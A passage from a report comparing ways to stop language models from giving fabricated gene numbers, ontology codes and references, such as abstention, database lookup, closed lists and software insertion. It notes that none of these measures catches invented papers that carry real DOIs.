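| Measure | Main cost | What it covers | Is a failure visible? | Errors it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Lost answers | Any code or reference | A refusal is, but a wrong guess is not | Real DOI for an invented paper; real source that does not support the claim |
| Lookup by the model | Searches and longer prompts | Records in the database | Rarely, unless the model adds a quotation | Real DOI for an invented paper; real source that does not support the claim |
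| GeneAgent's checks | Extra model calls and database queries | Claims about named genes | Partly, because the report can be wrong | Fabricated and mismatched identifiers in references; real DOI for an invented paper |
| Closed list | Keeping the list complete | Codes on the list | Only if the model can answer "none of these" | Mismatched identifier; real DOI for an invented paper; real source that does not support the claim |
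| Software writes the code | Building and maintaining the matching program | Records in connected databases | Yes if nothing matches, but not if the wrong record does | Real DOI for an invented paper; real source that does not support the claim |

For gene numbers and ontology codes, it is usually best to have software look up the identifier and insert it. The official lists are public, a lookup takes almost no effort, and a missing match leaves an empty field that a program can detect. Declining to give an identifier is more useful where no complete list exists, such as for old books and local reports.

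None of these measures detects an invented paper with a real DOI, so keeping such papers out depends on which databases the software searches. In May 2026, a tool that searched DataCite's records could have found the 1,655 false papers on Zenodo, while one that searched only Semantic Scholar would have found none. Searching only selective databases excludes many such papers, but also genuine work from small journals and repositories.
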